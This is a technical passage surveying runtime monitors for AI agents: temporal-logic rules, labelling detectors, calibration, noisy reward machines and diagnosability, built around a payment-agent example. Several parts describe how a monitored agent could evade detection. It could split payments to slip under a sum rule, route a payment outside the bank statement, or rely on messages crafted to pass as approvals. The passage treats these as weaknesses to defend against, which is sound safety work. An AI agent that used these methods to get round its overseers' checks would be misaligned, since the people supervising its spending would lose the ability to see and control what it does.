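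TRAC scored highest, even with a small labeller. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably help them, so they struggled mainly with reasoning about time, not with recognising events. The scoring somewhat favours TRAC because the reference answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose them by attributing a violation to a different step.

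A second experiment removed the labelling problem. Each step of an artificial log described a random animal, shape, colour and number, and the model had to classify the log as satisfying a rule or violating it. The simple rule was $\mathsf F(A\wedge\mathsf X\,\mathsf F\,B)$, which means that $A$ happens and $B$ happens at some later step. Half the logs satisfied it, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between $A$ and $B$ from 1 to 1,000 steps. The smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy eventually fell close to that of guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate on the simple rule, but on a rule that branches into 16 possible sequences of events, their accuracy also fell as the gap grew. Larger gaps came with longer logs, so length alone may explain part of the decline.

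Alamdari and colleagues used judges such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, and gave them no external tools. A current agent with a code interpreter could write a short program that scans the log for $A$ and then $B$, and that program would itself be a small monitor. We can therefore infer little about today's models from the size of the drop, but the reasons for doing the temporal part in code still hold.

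More recently, Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any training examples, to predict whether a run would fail within three steps. It did no better than a simple statistical method for spotting unusual logs, and far worse than their trained monitor. Because predicting a failure is a different task from checking a rule, this supports the TRAC result only indirectly.

### Acting before the violation

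Alamdari and colleagues also used the labels to prevent violations. At each step, their extended monitor samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps, labels them, and counts how many break a rule. If the share is too high, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the agent's prompt, based on what the formula still requires.
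- It takes the next action from a second copy of the model, whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these reduced violations, and the agents did about as well at their tasks as before. The size of the reduction varied between models. The forecast assumes that nothing new arrives from outside during the three steps. This assumption suits a kitchen simulator better than a payment agent, whose next action may depend on an invoice that hasn't arrived yet. Alamdari and colleagues also avoided models so strong that they rarely violated the rules, so a stronger agent may have less to gain.

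### What one wrong label does to the guarantee

The soundness theorem for TRAC covers any LTL formula but assumes a perfect labelling function. The theorem has no weaker version for a labeller that is right 99% of the time.

A single labelling error can make the monitor's verdict permanently wrong. Suppose the manager's conditional email ("go ahead once legal are happy") arrives on day 2, before the first payment, and the labeller mistakes it for an approval. TRAC then reports the approval rule as satisfied, and no later payment can change that verdict. Missing an approval is less serious, because the monitor reports a violation at the next payment and a person can check the email and dismiss the alarm.

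### Distance in an embedding space

Some agents act on camera images, and no log field records whether a proposition such as "the gripper is holding the cup" is true. Developers usually train a detector for each such proposition. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces from images. Images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so an engineer can define a proposition with a few reference images.

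In Embedding Temporal Logic, published in May, a basic proposition consists of a set of reference embeddings $Z$, a distance $d$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. For the current image with embedding $z_t$, the proposition is true if

$$\min_{z\in Z} d(z_t,z)\le\epsilon$$

which means that the image is close enough to at least one reference. The temporal operators work as in LTL. In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so "always not grasped" fails at the fourth step, where the robot has in fact taken hold of the object.

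The result depends heavily on $\epsilon$. One way to choose it is to try every distance in a labelled data set and keep the one with the best F1 score. The other is conformal calibration, which gives a guarantee about missed events:

1. Collect $n$ recorded runs in which the true value of the proposition is known at every step, and in which it is true at least once.
2. For each run, look only at the steps where the proposition is true, and write down the largest distance among them. This is the hardest case in the run, and any smaller threshold would miss it.
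3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, and calculate $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$.
4. Sort the $n$ distances and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold.

With 40 runs and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is $\lceil 36.9\rceil=37$, so the threshold is the 37th smallest of the 40 distances. The guarantee assumes that the next run comes from the same source as the other 40, so that the order of the 41 runs carries no information (statisticians call this exchangeability). The distance for the hardest case in the new run is then equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the ranking. With probability at least $37/41$, or about 90%, that distance is no larger than the threshold, and the detector misses no true step in that run.

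Because $k$ cannot exceed $n$, the formula requires at least 9 runs for a 90% guarantee, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both thresholds on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm. In each cell, the first figure is for the threshold with the best F1 score and the second for the conformal one:

| Proposition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The car has reached its goal | 87% → 79% | 83% → 93% |
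| The car is near the obstacle | 69% → 70% | 94% → 92% |
| The arm has grasped the object | 97.1% → 97.6% | 99.9% → 88.3% |
| The arm has placed the object | 90.1% → 92.6% | 100% → 91.6% |

The paper recommends the conformal threshold as the cautious choice, but it raised recall for only one of these four propositions. For the other three, the F1 threshold was already looser than a 90% guarantee requires, and calibration tightened it. An engineer who is mainly worried about missing events can use the larger of the two thresholds and keep the guarantee.

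On three simulated manipulation tasks, the average F1 score with the best threshold was 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two earlier methods that also use embeddings. On five recordings of real robots, it was 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model. That 2024 model has only 2 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

The method fails when two different situations look alike. For "the robot has released the object", precision was only 16%, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. The monitor got the order "grasp, then release" right in every test recording, but Kapoor and colleagues had selected recordings in which a release follows a grasp, so a detector that reports a release at almost every step would also pass. Text embeddings could have a similar weakness if they place "pay Northgate" and "don't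 pay Northgate" close together.

### Calibrating an approval detector

For *approved*, the dangerous error is a false positive, so the company should calibrate on messages that are not approvals. Suppose a model scores how closely each message resembles an approval. The company takes 19 past supplier conversations and notes the highest score among the non-approvals in each. For $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 19 scores, and only messages above it count as approvals. In a new conversation of the same kind, the chance that no non-approval will be counted as an approval is at least 90%. Huang and colleagues set their limit on false alarms similarly, by calibrating on successful runs.

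One conversation in ten is still too many when money is at stake. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, so it fails if the company switches models, managers change how they write, or a fraudster writes messages to look like approvals.

### Propositions that people disagree about

Calibration needs correct labels, but people disagree about what is correct for some propositions. Alamdari and colleagues mention the rule "always warmly greet the customer", but their experiments use concrete propositions, so a labelling accuracy of 0.98 does not show how accurately a detector would label "warmly". A company could replace the word with something easier to check, such as "the first message uses the customer's name and offers help". People would agree on the labels more often, but a cold message could satisfy the rule.

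The meaning of "same beneficiary" matters more for the payment agent. Northgate may have two vendor numbers and one bank account, or it may have sold its invoices to a finance company that now collects payment. The rule's purpose can decide such cases. If the limit is meant to cap spending with an unapproved supplier, any payment of a Northgate invoice counts, whoever receives the money.

A labelling guide records these decisions with examples. For *approved*, it might begin like this:

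| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manager: "Northgate is approved." | true | Explicit, and from someone with authority |
| Manager: "Go ahead once legal are happy." | false | The condition is still open |
| Northgate's invoice: "Your manager has approved this." | false | A supplier cannot approve itself |
| Manager: "Fine", after a question about both Northgate and Eastbrook | unknown | It may refer to either supplier |

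*VEPA* (2026), another guardrail for agents, gives its labelling model instructions much like such a guide. The model may use only the listed values, must answer "unknown" where the log does not support a value, and must not infer consent without positive evidence. It treats a user's request as background until the agent acts on it.

LTL has no "unknown" value, so the company has to convert each unknown to true or false. The safe choice depends on the proposition's role in the rule. In "no payment before approval", an unknown approval should count as false and an unknown payment as true, because both choices make an alarm more likely.

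"Same beneficiary" has a further complication, because the monitor must group payments by beneficiary and add up each group. A detector that compares payments in pairs may link A to B and B to C but not A to C. If the company merges all three, one wrong link can combine the totals of two unrelated suppliers. If it doesn't merge them, one supplier may get two separate limits.

### Agreement between people

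To test the guide, two people should label the same messages without consulting each other. Simple agreement is misleading when a proposition is rarely true. Suppose that, out of 200 messages, both people mark the same 6 as approvals, and each marks 4 others that the other does not. They agree on 192 messages, or 96%. But each marked 10 messages, or 5%, so by chance alone they would agree on $0.05^2+0.95^2=90.5\%$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

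$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.96-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Of the 14 messages that at least one person considered an approval, the two people agreed on only 6. They should discuss the other 8, add their decisions to the guide, and repeat the test on new messages. If they still disagree, the proposition is too vague to support an automatic penalty.

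Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), human annotators marked four correct refusals as errors because the reference answer was written as if the agent had acted. Some of the refused requests were to cancel events that did not exist. A labelling guide should therefore cover cases where the right action is to do nothing.

### Measuring a detector and choosing its threshold

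If one message in 200 is an approval, a detector that always returns "no" is 99.5% accurate but never finds an approval. The company should therefore measure precision and recall separately for each proposition. Precision is easy to estimate by checking a sample of the messages that the detector classified as approvals. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed approvals are scattered among thousands of rejected messages. Adding known approvals in varied wording to a test set helps, although invented ones may be easier to recognise than real ones.

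The threshold should reflect what each error costs. Suppose wrongly treating a message as an approval costs the company €5,000 on average, and asking the manager to confirm costs €20 of working time. If $p$ is the probability that the message is an approval, accepting it without asking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\times 5{,}000$ euros, which is below €20 only if $p$ is above 99.6%.

To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.4%, the company would have to check about 750 accepted messages and find no errors. A confidence score of 99.6% from the model is not enough to establish this. If managers approve only a few suppliers a month, asking every time takes less work than collecting that evidence.

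### Whether to let a model read free text

Some researchers want no language model anywhere in the check. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares typed tool calls directly with a temporal formula, without a model as judge. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* computes its scores from the log, a reference specification and a replay in a simulator, with no judgement by a model or a person. Anyone can repeat such a check and get the same result, and persuasive wording in an email can't change that result.

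Alamdari and colleagues reply, as does *MENTOR*, that much of what matters to a rule exists only in text. A deterministic check cannot use a tool result written in prose, and a monitor that ignores conversation would treat every approval given there as missing. TRAC and *MENTOR* also leave the temporal verdict to a program, so the dispute is only about how to decide which propositions are true. Kekatos and colleagues exclude the meaning of free text from their monitor but call a semantic check a necessary complement. *MENTOR* acknowledges that its labeller adds variability and leaves open how far deterministic labelling could replace it.

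Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues represent each event with both the typed arguments of the tool call and a set of semantic labels, so that rules about structure and rules about meaning can apply to the same event.

For the payment agent, the company can create the structured record itself by giving managers an approval button and accepting nothing else as *approved*. This removes the hardest labelling problem. A language model can still read the emails, as long as its labels can only add restrictions. It might flag an apparent withdrawal of approval, or a gift card that looks like a payment to Northgate. If the model misses something, the monitor still catches everything it would have caught without the model, and if the model flags something wrongly, the result is a false alarm.

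## How detector errors build up over a long run

A detector that is right at 98% of steps sounds accurate, but a monitor uses its output at every step of a run that may last for years. If a detector makes a false report with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

Suppose a detector errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of the other steps. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the chance of at least one error is 87% after 100 steps. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, it is 63% after 10,000 steps. Keeping it below 1% over 10,000 steps would require a detector that errs about once in a million steps.

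The effect of a single detector error depends on the rule. The monitor for $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ cannot leave its "violated" state. If the detector falsely reports *over* on day 5, the verdict is "violated" from that day on, and a real breach on day 200 does not change it. The invoice rule $\mathsf G(\mathit{invoice}\to\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid})$ recovers from a similar error. After a false *invoice*, the rule requires a payment, and the next real payment satisfies that requirement.

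### Missed payments

Errors in the other direction also add up. Suppose the agent pays Northgate €900 twelve times within 30 days, which makes €10,800, and the detector finds each payment with probability 0.9. Eleven payments come to only €9,900, so the sum rule fires only if the detector finds all twelve. The chance of that is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. It improves if the agent goes further over the limit, because the detector can then miss some payments and still find enough:

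| Payments of €900 | True total | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | €10,800 | 28% |
| 13 | €11,700 | 62% |
| 14 | €12,600 | 84% |
| 15 | €13,500 | 94% |

Splitting the money into smaller payments therefore helps evade the detector as well as the limit. If the agent paid the same €10,800 in two instalments, the monitor would raise an alarm 81% of the time. With hundreds of tiny payments, the observed total would be near €9,720, or 90% of the true total, and the monitor would almost never raise an alarm. The detector would have to find 99.6% of payments for the monitor to have a 95% chance of catching the twelve payments.

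### When errors share a cause

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real detectors often repeat their mistakes. For example, keyword detectors repeatedly misclassify the same tools, and a language model that misreads an email will probably misread it the next time too.

The chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, however the errors depend on each other. One error per million steps therefore gives at most a 1% chance over 10,000 steps. Missed payments have no such useful limit. If the detector finds each of the twelve payments with probability 0.9, the chance that it finds all of them can be anything from 0 to 90%, depending on how the misses are related. It is 90% if the detector always finds all twelve or misses all twelve, for instance because they all go through one website that it may or may not cover.

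The study that set out this problem for reward machines is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. A learning agent needs to know which state its reward machine is in, for example whether it has already collected the gold. If its detectors are fallible, it can only estimate that state. Li and colleagues compared three ways to do so:

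- *Naive* treats each detector output as a fact and moves the machine accordingly.
- *Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) keeps a probability for every machine state and updates these at each step, treating the detector's errors as independent.
- *Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) uses a model that estimates the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history.

With $\tilde u_t[u]$ for the probability of state $u$ at step $t$, and $M_t[\sigma]$ for the probability that the detectors give to the set of propositions $\sigma$, the IBU update is

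$$\tilde u_t[u]=\sum_{u',\,\sigma\,:\;\delta(u',\sigma)=u}\tilde u_{t-1}[u']\;M_t[\sigma]$$

The sum runs over every way to arrive in $u$, from an earlier state $u'$ by reading $\sigma$.

In one test, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it digs at a cell that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. IBU gives a 30% probability that the robot has gold after one dig, 51% after two digs in the same cell, and $1-0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, which is 97% for ten digs. The correct probability stays at 30%, because the same cell either contains gold or does not. IBU's answer, which is the false-alarm formula with $\varepsilon=0.3$, would be correct if the robot dug at $k$ different cells, each with an independent 30% chance of containing gold.

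The agents learned to act on these estimates, with different results in three environments:

| | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs at a pyrite cell and goes straight to the depot | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Goes in and does the chores |
| IBU | Digs in the same places again and again | Waits for green | Wanders about outside |
| TDM | Digs in several different places | Waits for green | Goes in and does the chores |

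The traffic-light agent drives to pick up a package and has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light if it reverses through the intersection. Because the light is red less than half the time, the Naive tracker records "no violation" every time, and the agent saves time by driving backwards. IBU instead records the probability of a violation, and with this the agent learned to face the light and wait.

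In the kitchen, IBU was the one that failed. Each of three chores has a one-third chance of being done at the start, and the agent cannot see which are done until it goes in. IBU counts that one-third chance as new evidence at every step the agent spends outside, so after $t$ steps it estimates the probability that a given chore is done as $1-(2/3)^t$. After ten steps, that is 98%, and the agent has little reason to enter. Naive's estimate was also wrong, but it succeeded because it assumed that no chore was done, which happened to send the agent inside.

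Li and colleagues call a tracker consistent if it always produces the correct probabilities when given the best possible detector. All three trackers are consistent when the agent's observations determine which propositions are true. Under partial observability, when the observations do not determine this, only TDM is consistent. Naive fails because it cannot represent a 50% chance.

The proof that IBU fails uses an abstract version of the following case. An email on Monday leaves a 50% chance that the manager has approved Northgate, and an email on Tuesday makes clear that the approval was for Eastbrook. The probability that Northgate is approved should drop to zero. But on Monday IBU moved half of the probability into the state "approved", and the machine has no transition out of that state, so the probability stays at 50% or more whatever the detector reports on Tuesday. Keeping probabilities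 therefore does not prevent an error from becoming permanent.

TDM performed almost as well as an agent that could see the true propositions, but it has the heaviest training requirements. For the traffic light, the kitchen and a third environment with a robot car, Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 runs each, with every step labelled with the true state of the reward machine. The model works for only one reward machine, so a new rule requires new training. They also warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn. For a payment agent, the rare transition is the breach, and a company with one breach a year has almost no examples to train on.

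They also tried GPT-4o as the traffic light detector, without training it for the task. Naive and IBU tracked the machine's state nearly as well with GPT-4o's labels as with labels from a specially trained model. Current models would presumably label more accurately, but IBU would still rely on its independence assumption.

In the robot car environment, all three methods led to good behaviour, although only TDM's estimates were accurate on random runs. The car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the detectors were least certain at the edge of the range that counts as touching. The agent could drive closer to reduce this uncertainty. Similarly, a payment agent can reduce its uncertainty about an email if it can ask the manager what the email meant.

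### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, a method that Parac and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses a harder task, in which the agent does not know the reward machine in advance and has to learn it from runs where the detectors make mistakes.

The method first converts each detector output into a probability by Bayes' rule. Suppose a coffee sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none, and 2 of the 108 squares in an office have coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is

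$$\frac{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}+0.01\cdot\frac{106}{108}}\approx 0.65$$

It is so low because coffee is rare, and the many other squares produce more than half as many false reports as there are true ones. A detector for approvals has the same problem.

Prob-IRM then draws ten definite traces at random from the probabilities for each run. ILASP, a logic-learning program, searches for a simple reward machine that explains most of these traces. Each trace the machine fails to explain adds a penalty, so ILASP can leave traces that look like sensor errors unexplained. Meanwhile, the agent tracks the machine's state with IBU. If the estimated final states repeatedly disagree with how the runs ended, ILASP learns a new machine.

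Parac and colleagues tested the method in a simulated office and in a simulated pool of moving coloured balls. In the main experiments, the first sensor that the task needs was noisy (both of them in the task with coffee and mail), with an accuracy of 100%, 90% or 80%:

| Task | 100% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee to the office | solved | solved | solved, but learning takes longer |
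| Bring coffee and mail | solved | solved | solved |
| Visit four places in order | solved | solved | worse, because of one difficult set of maps |
| Touch coloured balls (three tasks) | solved | solved | solved |

An older method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors, but much worse with noisy ones. A neural network with memory but no reward machine failed all the office tasks at every noise level.

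Task length mattered more than these results suggest. With sensors at 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. The paper's explanation is that the chance of a successful run with no sensor errors falls exponentially with task length, which leaves the program too few clean examples. A month of payments is a much longer task than visiting five places.

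In one experiment on the coffee task, all three relevant sensors were noisy, and the learned machine did better than a correct one written by hand. With the correct machine, each step added a little to the estimated probability that the agent had already finished. Runs stopped when that probability reached 50%, so some ended before the agent had delivered anything. The probability rose more slowly with the learned machine. A formula that states the rule exactly can therefore be a poor choice for a monitor that tracks probabilities, if each step adds a small probability to a state that the monitor cannot leave.

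Prob-IRM also has the gold-mining error because it uses IBU. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the agent stays on one square while the coffee sensor fires three times. The estimated probability of having coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new. They report that the error had little effect in their experiments, which is plausible for agents that keep moving. It may matter more for a monitor that rereads the same email thread every day, because the monitor, like the agent that stays on one square, processes the same evidence repeatedly.

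The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain how each run ended. Somebody can easily check whether coffee arrived in an office, but a payment agent's run may have no end, and the company is still trying to find out whether the agent broke a rule.

### Which formulas survive a faulty channel

A company can choose rules that tolerate faults in the trace instead of repairing it. Ferguson and colleagues introduced a logic called EDMon in September 2026 to analyse this tolerance. It covers four faults that can occur between a system and its monitor: a lost step, a repeated step, two neighbouring steps swapped, and a corrupted step, whose propositions change arbitrarily.

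Two definitions, which Ferguson and colleagues take from earlier work on noisy monitoring, describe how well a formula copes. A formula is immune to a fault if the fault never changes the verdict. A single verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the faulty trace, it is also correct for the original one. For three of the payment rules, the definitions give these results:

| Fault | $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ | At most three payments | No payment before approval |
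|---|---|---|---|
| Lost step | "violated" is trustworthy | "violated" is trustworthy | any verdict may be wrong |
| Repeated step | immune | "violated" may be wrong | immune |
| Swapped steps | immune | immune | only "undecided" is trustworthy |
| Corrupted step | any verdict may be wrong | any verdict may be wrong | any verdict may be wrong |

Losing steps cannot create a breach of the first two rules, but losing an approval makes a permitted payment look forbidden. Swapping an approval with the payment after it has the same effect. A swap cannot affect an undecided verdict, because neither event has appeared yet. Repeating a step can turn one payment into two, which affects only a rule that counts payments. Repetition cannot affect any formula without the "next" operator, which the counting formula needs.

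The table applies to faults that occur after the detectors have run. If a payment disappears before the detector for *over* adds it to the total, the 28% calculation applies instead. Transaction numbers and timestamps help at that earlier stage because they expose repeated and swapped entries.

Corruption is the worst of the four, but counting rules can allow for it. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most $l$ steps are corrupt, an event seen at least $k+l$ times must have happened at least $k$ times, and an event seen fewer than $k$ times must have happened fewer than $k+l$ times. They also prove that no weaker LTL condition on the observed trace would be enough.

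If the rule is "at most three payments" and up to two steps may be corrupt, six sightings prove that the agent made at least four payments and broke the rule. Fewer than two sightings prove that it complied. With two to five sightings, the agent may or may not have complied, so the company has to choose between risking false alarms and risking missed breaches. It can avoid all false alarms by waiting for the sixth sighting, or catch every breach by raising the alarm at the second.

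The same reasoning works for sums if payments have a maximum size. If the agent can pay Northgate at most €900 at a time, and the detector misses at most two payments in 30 days, the missing amount is at most €1,800. An alarm that goes off above €8,200 then catches every breach. If the detector finds each payment with probability 0.9, lowering the threshold from €10,000 to €8,200 raises the chance of catching the twelve payments from 28% to 89%. It also causes false alarms for suppliers whose true total is between €8,200 and €10,000.

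A fixed allowance for errors does not work for a count over the agent's whole life, because errors keep accumulating. At one error per 10,000 steps, the chance of more than three errors is about 2% after 10,000 steps and 99% after 100,000. A rule with a 30-day window needs to allow only for errors within those 30 days.

### Propositions with degrees of belief

A true-or-false trace hides how good the evidence was. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, published in 2026, replace each truth value with an opinion. An opinion consists of a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, and a base rate $a$, the probability to assume without any evidence. From $r$ pieces of evidence for a proposition and $s$ pieces against it, they calculate

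$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $W$ is usually 2. The estimated probability is $b+a\cdot u$.

Suppose 5% of messages are approvals. Three pieces of evidence for *approved* and none against give $b=0.6$, $d=0$ and $u=0.4$, so the probability is 62%. Sixty pieces for and 38 against give $b=0.6$, $d=0.38$ and $u=0.02$, so the probability is 60%. A single probability makes the two cases look almost the same, but the monitor should look for more evidence in the first case, while in the second it already has plenty and the evidence conflicts.

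The temporal operators combine opinions from successive steps. Herd and colleagues deliberately set no default method, so the user has to choose one. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence and suits independent observations, while averaging fusion suits observations that depend on each other. If the same email supports *approved* at three successive steps, cumulative fusion raises the belief from 1/3 to 3/5, which is the gold-mining error again, while averaging leaves it at 1/3. The logic makes the assumption about independence explicit, but the user still has to know which assumption is right.

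Their reading of "always" suits a lasting fact, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", better than a rule that one event can break. If Northgate's total is under the limit on 99 days and over it on one, cumulative fusion with one piece of evidence per day gives a disbelief of 1/102, or about 1%. Their formal definition applies the test for a violation to the accumulated evidence, so one clear breach could go unnoticed after many days under the limit. For a spending limit, the company should test each day's opinion separately.

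Once the evidence against an "always" formula passes the threshold, the monitor stops combining evidence, so later evidence for the formula cannot cancel the violation. This is right when the violation is real, but it also makes a false violation permanent. The logic has no "until" operator yet, so the approval rule must be written as $\mathsf G(\mathit{paid}\to\mathit{cleared})$.

### Resets, beliefs and second opinions

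Resetting the monitor after each alarm is the simplest remedy. It turns a permanent false verdict into a single false alarm, which a person can check and dismiss. If the detector makes one error per 10,000 steps on average, people can keep up with the checks, but at one error per 50 steps they would soon stop reading the alarms. A reset doesn't correct for payments the detector missed. For those, the company can replace the monitor's running total with the bank's figures once a week, so that no missed bank payment stays out of the total for more than a week.

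Belief tracking helps when a detector is often uncertain and outputs a measure of its uncertainty, as with the traffic light. It needs either independent detector errors or a model of how the errors depend on each other, and a company with few breaches will lack the data to train that model. A modest, practical version is to update the monitor's belief once per email or invoice, however often it reads the document, just as the TDM agent in the gold mine updated only on the first dig at each cell.

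The company can also collect independent evidence by using more than one detector. Suppose each makes a false report at 2% of steps and finds 90% of payments:

| An event counts if | At least one false report in 100 steps | Alarm for the twelve payments |
|---|---|---|
| one detector reports it (only one in use) | 87% | 28% |
| both of two report it | 4% | 8% |
| either of two reports it | 98% | 89% |
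| at least two of three report it | 11% | 71% |

With two detectors, the company can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Three detectors with a majority vote reduce both.

All of this assumes that the detectors make errors independently. Suppose half of each detector's false reports have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous email that all three misread. All three are then wrong together at 1% of steps, and so is their majority vote. The chance of a false report in 100 steps rises from 11% to 64%, and adding more detectors of the same kind cannot bring it below 63%. Three language models trained on similar text, or one model asked three times, are likely to share errors in this way.

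Sources that fail in different ways are more useful than extra copies of one source. Ferguson and colleagues prove a small result of this kind. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring steps and another may corrupt one step, and both show an invoice, then an approval, then a payment, with one event per step. The first two steps are then certain. If the first channel had swapped two of the three steps, both would be wrong, and the second channel could not match it with only one corrupt step. The third step remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with a fourth step that neither channel has shown yet. The first two steps are enough for the approval rule, because they establish that the approval came before any payment.

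A payment agent's own log and the bank's statement are a good pair in this sense, because a misread email does not affect the statement and a late bank entry does not affect the log. Both can still miss some of the same events. If the agent persuades a customer to settle Northgate's invoice directly, the payment does not appear on the statement, and the agent's log may contain only a polite email.

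## Forbidden consequences the agent never observes

A second detector or a bank statement helps only if its contents depend on what happened, and some outcomes do not affect any record the company holds. Suppose the company also forbids its money from reaching sanctioned firms. A manager approves Northgate, the agent pays it €4,000, and a week later Northgate passes the money on to a sanctioned firm. The agent's log contains an invoice, an approval, a transfer and a receipt, and it would contain the same four entries if Northgate had kept the money.

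### Two histories, one verdict

Let $h$ be the history in which Northgate forwards the money and $h'$ the one in which Northgate keeps the money. Let $\mathit{obs}(h)$ be everything the monitor receives from $h$. A monitor is a function $M$ whose only input is the observations, so if $\mathit{obs}(h)=\mathit{obs}(h')$, then $M(\mathit{obs}(h))=M(\mathit{obs}(h'))$. Every monitor therefore gives the same verdict in both cases, as with the log that lacked payment amounts.

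Only $h$ contains the forbidden outcome, so reporting "violated" is wrong for $h'$ and reporting "no violation" is wrong for $h$. The monitor can avoid both errors only by reporting "undecided".

Random choices, which language models make, don't help a monitor tell $h$ from $h'$. If it raises an alarm in $h$ with 30% probability, it also raises one in $h'$ with 30% probability, so its detection rate on this pair always equals its false-alarm rate. A model might still estimate that 3% of suppliers like Northgate forward money. This can be a useful measure of risk, but it is the same whether or not Northgate does.

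The company could add payment amounts to its log, but none of its software ever had information about what Northgate did with the money.

What the company can do depends on where the effect eventually appears:

- **Nowhere.** Northgate hands over the money in cash, and nobody records it. Waiting won't help, so the company has to change the rule or accept the risk.
- **In the agent's log, but later.** Northgate's bank discovers the transfer and freezes the account, and the agent's next payment bounces. The company may be able to work backwards from the bounced payment.
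- **In somebody else's records.** Northgate's bank sees the transfer on the same day but does not tell the company. The evidence exists, and the company needs a way to get it.

### Working backwards from later evidence

A system is diagnosable if an observer can always infer a hidden event within a fixed number of steps after it happens. Bollig's lecture notes from April 2026 illustrate this with four small systems, in which the observer sees the propositions $p$ and $r$ but not $e$. For Northgate, let $p$ mean "the bank accepts payments as usual", $r$ "the bank rejects payments because the account is frozen", and $e$ "Northgate forwards money to a sanctioned firm". In all four systems, $e$ may never happen, in which case the observer sees $p$ at every step.

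| System | Trace if $e$ happens | What the observer sees | Delay until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | $\{p\}\dots\{p,e\}\{p\}\{r\}\{r\}\dots$ | One more normal step after the event, then only rejections | 2 steps |
| $S_2$ | $\{p\}\dots\{p,e\}\{p\}\{p\}\dots$ | Normal steps forever | No detection |
| $S_3$ | $\{p\}\dots\{e\}\{p\}\{p\}\dots$ | An empty step at the moment of the event | None |
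| $S_4$ | $\{p\}\dots\{p,e\}\{p\}\dots\{p\}\{r\}\{r\}\dots$ | Any number of normal steps, then only rejections | Finite, but with no upper limit |

Only $S_1$ and $S_3$ are diagnosable. In $S_2$, the trace with the event looks exactly like the trace without it, so no monitor can tell them apart. In $S_4$, the bank always freezes the account eventually, but it may take a week or ten years, so the freeze is of little use if the company has 30 days to recover a payment.

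(One example in the notes says that immediate detection fails in all four systems. The definitions and a later example give $S_3$ a delay of zero.)

$S_3$ works only if the log has an entry for every step, including steps at which nothing visible happens. If the log records only events, the empty step disappears and $S_3$ looks the same as $S_2$. A company can prevent this by having the software write a status entry at regular intervals, so that periods without events also appear in the log.

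Bollig proves that a single observer can detect every event within $D$ steps if and only if it can confirm, with a delay of $D$ steps, that no event has occurred. In $S_1$, for example, an observer who has seen no rejection so far knows that Northgate had forwarded nothing as of two steps ago.

A program can test a model for diagnosability by searching for two histories with the same observations, one in which the event happened at least $D$ steps ago and one in which it has not happened. If no such pair exists, an observer can detect every event within $D$ steps. The search takes time polynomial in $D$ and the size of the model, so the company can run it before the agent makes its first payment.

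### A logic for what the monitor knows

Epistemic temporal logic extends LTL with an operator $\mathsf K$, "the monitor knows". For a history $w$ and a step $k$,

$$w,k\models\mathsf K\,\varphi\quad\text{if and only if}\quad w',k\models\varphi\ \text{ for every possible } w' \text{ with } \mathit{obs}(w'_{\le k})=\mathit{obs}(w_{\le k})$$

where $w_{\le k}$ is the history up to step $k$. The monitor knows something if it is true in every possible history that fits the observations so far. With $\mathsf O$ for "once", the formula $\mathsf K\,\mathsf O\,e$ means that the monitor knows the event has occurred. Diagnosability with a delay of $D$ is then

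$$\mathsf G\,(e\to\mathsf X^D\,\mathsf K\,\mathsf O\,e)$$

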